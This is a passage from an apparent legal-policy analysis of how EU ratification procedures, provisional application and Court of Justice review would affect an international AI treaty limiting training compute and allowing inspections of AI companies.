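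National ratification lets a small part of the EU's population hold up an agreement for everyone. In April 2016 the Netherlands held an advisory referendum on the EU's association agreement with Ukraine. Turnout was 32%, just enough for a valid result, and 61% of those voting opposed the Dutch law approving the agreement. Every member state had to ratify, so the Dutch government could have stopped the agreement by refusing. It could also have blocked the EU's own decision, because association agreements need unanimity in the Council.

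That December, EU leaders adopted a decision stating that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for EU membership or oblige member states to give it military aid. The Dutch parliament then approved the agreement, which took full effect in September 2017. An AI treaty could face the same problem if voters objected to foreign inspectors, though a similar clarification would not help much if inspections were the treaty's whole purpose.

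In October 2016 Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, nearly stopped the EU's trade agreement with Canada (CETA) by refusing to let Belgium sign it. Wallonia gave way after the EU and Canada agreed on a joint interpretation of the text and Belgium promised to ask the Court of Justice to review CETA's investment tribunal. Other member states could also need regional consent for an AI treaty. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Mercosur trade agreement signed starting ratification process* notes that mixed agreements sometimes require the approval of regions as well as national parliaments.

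In July 2020 the Cypriot parliament voted against CETA by 37 votes to 18, mainly because members wanted better protection for the name of halloumi cheese. The government did not give formal notice of refusal, so the parts of CETA already in use stayed in use. Van der Loo and Wessel explain that a parliament's vote against a treaty has no effect outside its own country until the government gives notice that it will not ratify.

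EU law puts some pressure on governments that are slow to ratify. Van der Loo and Wessel think a member state that has signed a mixed agreement must at least start its national ratification procedure. If the Council had set a binding deadline, the Commission could sue a government that did nothing. But neither institution could force a parliament to vote yes, because that would make the vote pointless.

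The table shows how the four views differ, assuming that the Council acts by qualified majority and that the main treaty can enter into force even if some European countries have not joined.

| Who joins | Consents needed in Europe | What a refusal can do |
|---|---|---|
| States, with a regional inspectorate in the inspection agreement | 27 national ratifications of the treaty, plus consent to the inspection agreement | A state can stay out of the treaty, and can delay inspections for everyone if the inspection agreement needs all its signatories |
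| States only | 27 national ratifications, plus EU permission for any part within its exclusive competence | A state can stay out, and the Council or Parliament can withhold permission from all of them |
| EU and member states | The Council, Parliament and 27 national ratifications | A state can stay out, but cannot keep the EU out unless the treaty makes the EU wait |
| EU alone | The Council and Parliament | A blocking minority in the Council or a majority in Parliament can keep the EU out |

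Some treaties make the EU wait for its member states. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an organization can join only after a majority of its member states have joined. Negotiators might want such a clause in an AI treaty to ensure that national governments accept the treaty's military duties, but it would bring back much of the delay that separate EU membership could avoid.

### Applying a treaty before ratification

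Provisional application lets parties apply some or all of a treaty while ratification continues. The Council can approve this for the EU when it authorizes signature, without waiting for Parliament's consent. The EU applied most of its trade agreement with South Korea from July 2011, more than four years before it fully entered into force, and has applied most of CETA since September 2017.

Under an AI treaty, the EU could start by applying duties within its own powers, such as reporting on models meant for the EU market. Only the member states could apply the duty to declare military computing clusters, and they could promise to do so provisionally if the treaty and their constitutions allowed it.

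A state can join a disarmament treaty and admit inspectors within weeks. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013 and agreed to apply it provisionally for the month before it took effect there. International inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. But the United States was threatening Syria with military strikes, and the Syrian government did not need the cooperation of 27 parliaments or private companies.

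If an agreement needs every member state's signature before it can be provisionally applied, one government can still block it by refusing to sign, as Belgium almost did with CETA. Once provisional application begins, however, a single member state cannot end the EU's provisional application. Van der Loo and Wessel argue that only the EU can do that, through a Council decision. *No Easy Exit* goes further and argues that applying CETA early created a lock-in that would prevent a formal national veto.

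That argument is less convincing for inspections than for tariffs, because ending provisional application can restore a tariff but can't erase what foreign inspectors have already learned about a company's models. The Council of the EU has said that provisional application of CETA must end if a member state's ratification fails permanently and its government gives formal notice. Parliament rejected the 2010 agreement on bank records less than two weeks after its provisional application began, and its application ended.

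Leaving can also be quicker during provisional application. Under CETA, provisional application ends on the first day of the second month after notice, while withdrawal from the full agreement takes 180 days. If an AI treaty had the same rules, a country could study its rivals' declarations and leave within two months. Negotiators could require longer notice and delay the most sensitive inspections until after ratification.

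### Review by the Court of Justice

Before the EU concludes a treaty, any member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice under Article 218(11) whether the treaty is compatible with the EU's founding treaties. If the Court says no, the treaty cannot enter into force for the EU unless the parties amend it or the member states change the founding treaties. All 27 member states would have to ratify any change to the founding treaties.

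The Court took about 17 months to give its opinion on the European Convention on Human Rights and nearly 20 to give the one on CETA. In January 2026, Parliament asked for an opinion on the EU's agreement with Mercosur, a group of South American countries. Verfassungsblog warned that by doing so Parliament might lose its formal say over when the trade part began to apply. Opponents of an AI treaty could request an opinion to delay it, while supporters could request one early, when the text would still be fairly easy to change.

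An AI treaty would be most vulnerable if it gave an outside body power over EU law, because the Court insists on having the final word on what that law means. The EU can accept an international court's binding decisions about a treaty, as it does in the World Trade Organization, but it cannot let that court give binding interpretations of EU law.

This principle stopped the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights, even though Article 6 of the Treaty on European Union requires it to join. In Opinion 2/13 of December 2014, the Court of Justice rejected a draft agreement that negotiators had finished the year before. Under the draft, a person could complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg about a measure that involved both a member state and the EU. When the EU asked to join such a case, the Strasbourg court would have considered how EU law divided powers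 between the two. The Court of Justice held that only it could decide that question.

It also objected that member states might take disputes with one another about EU law to the Strasbourg court, and that this court could review foreign and security policy measures that the Court of Justice mostly cannot. Twelve years later, the EU has still not joined the convention.

The Court was more accommodating in Opinion 1/17, in April 2019. Belgium had promised Wallonia that it would ask about the CETA tribunal, where Canadian investors can claim compensation from the EU or its member states. The Court allowed it because the tribunal interprets only CETA, treats EU law as a matter of fact and follows the meaning that EU courts have given it. The EU itself decides whether it or a member state will defend a case. The tribunal can award money but cannot annul a law, and CETA's safeguards prevent it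 from questioning how much protection the EU chooses to give the public.

### An order to stop a training run

Suppose an AI treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and an international inspectorate finds that a company near Lyon has reached 1.3 × 10²⁶. The inspectorate could probably make this finding without breaching the Court's rule, because it would be comparing the run with a number in the treaty and would not need to interpret the AI Act.

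If the company said that part of the run was for the French army, the inspectorate would need to know whether France or the EU had to stop it. Under Opinion 2/13, the inspectorate could not decide that for them. CETA offers a solution by having the EU answer the question itself, but it gives the EU 50 days to reply, and a training run could finish by then. An AI treaty would need a deadline of hours, or a list prepared in advance showing who is responsible for each site.

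The order to stop is harder to defend than the finding. The CETA tribunal can only award compensation, so Opinion 1/17 does not show that an outside body may give direct orders to European companies. The EU could argue that it had accepted the limit and that the inspectorate was merely applying it. That argument would be fairly strong if the limit were a fixed number, but much weaker if the inspectorate could stop any run it considered too dangerous. The inspectorate would then be deciding how much risk Europeans should accept, a judgment the AI Act leaves largely to EU institutions.

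It would be safer for the inspectorate to send its order to the EU, which would then use EU law to order the company to stop. The company could challenge the EU's order in the EU courts. The EU once froze a Saudi businessman's assets to carry out a UN Security Council decision, but in the Kadi case of 2008 the Court annulled the measure because he had no fair chance to contest the accusations against him. An AI company would likewise need to see enough of the inspectors' evidence to answer it.

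This design is risky for other countries because a European judge could suspend the order while the case continued, and the company might then finish the run before losing. Negotiators could require the run to stay paused during an appeal, with compensation if the inspectors were wrong. The Court might accept a short pause more readily than a permanent ban without a hearing.

Keeping the EU out of the treaty would not entirely avoid the problem. In 2001 Ireland took the United Kingdom to an international tribunal over pollution from a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that Ireland had broken EU law, because the dispute partly concerned EU rules and belonged in the EU's courts. If only states joined an AI treaty, Germany could still ask international inspectors to check a Dutch data centre, but it could not take a dispute with the Netherlands about the AI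 Act to the treaty's tribunal.
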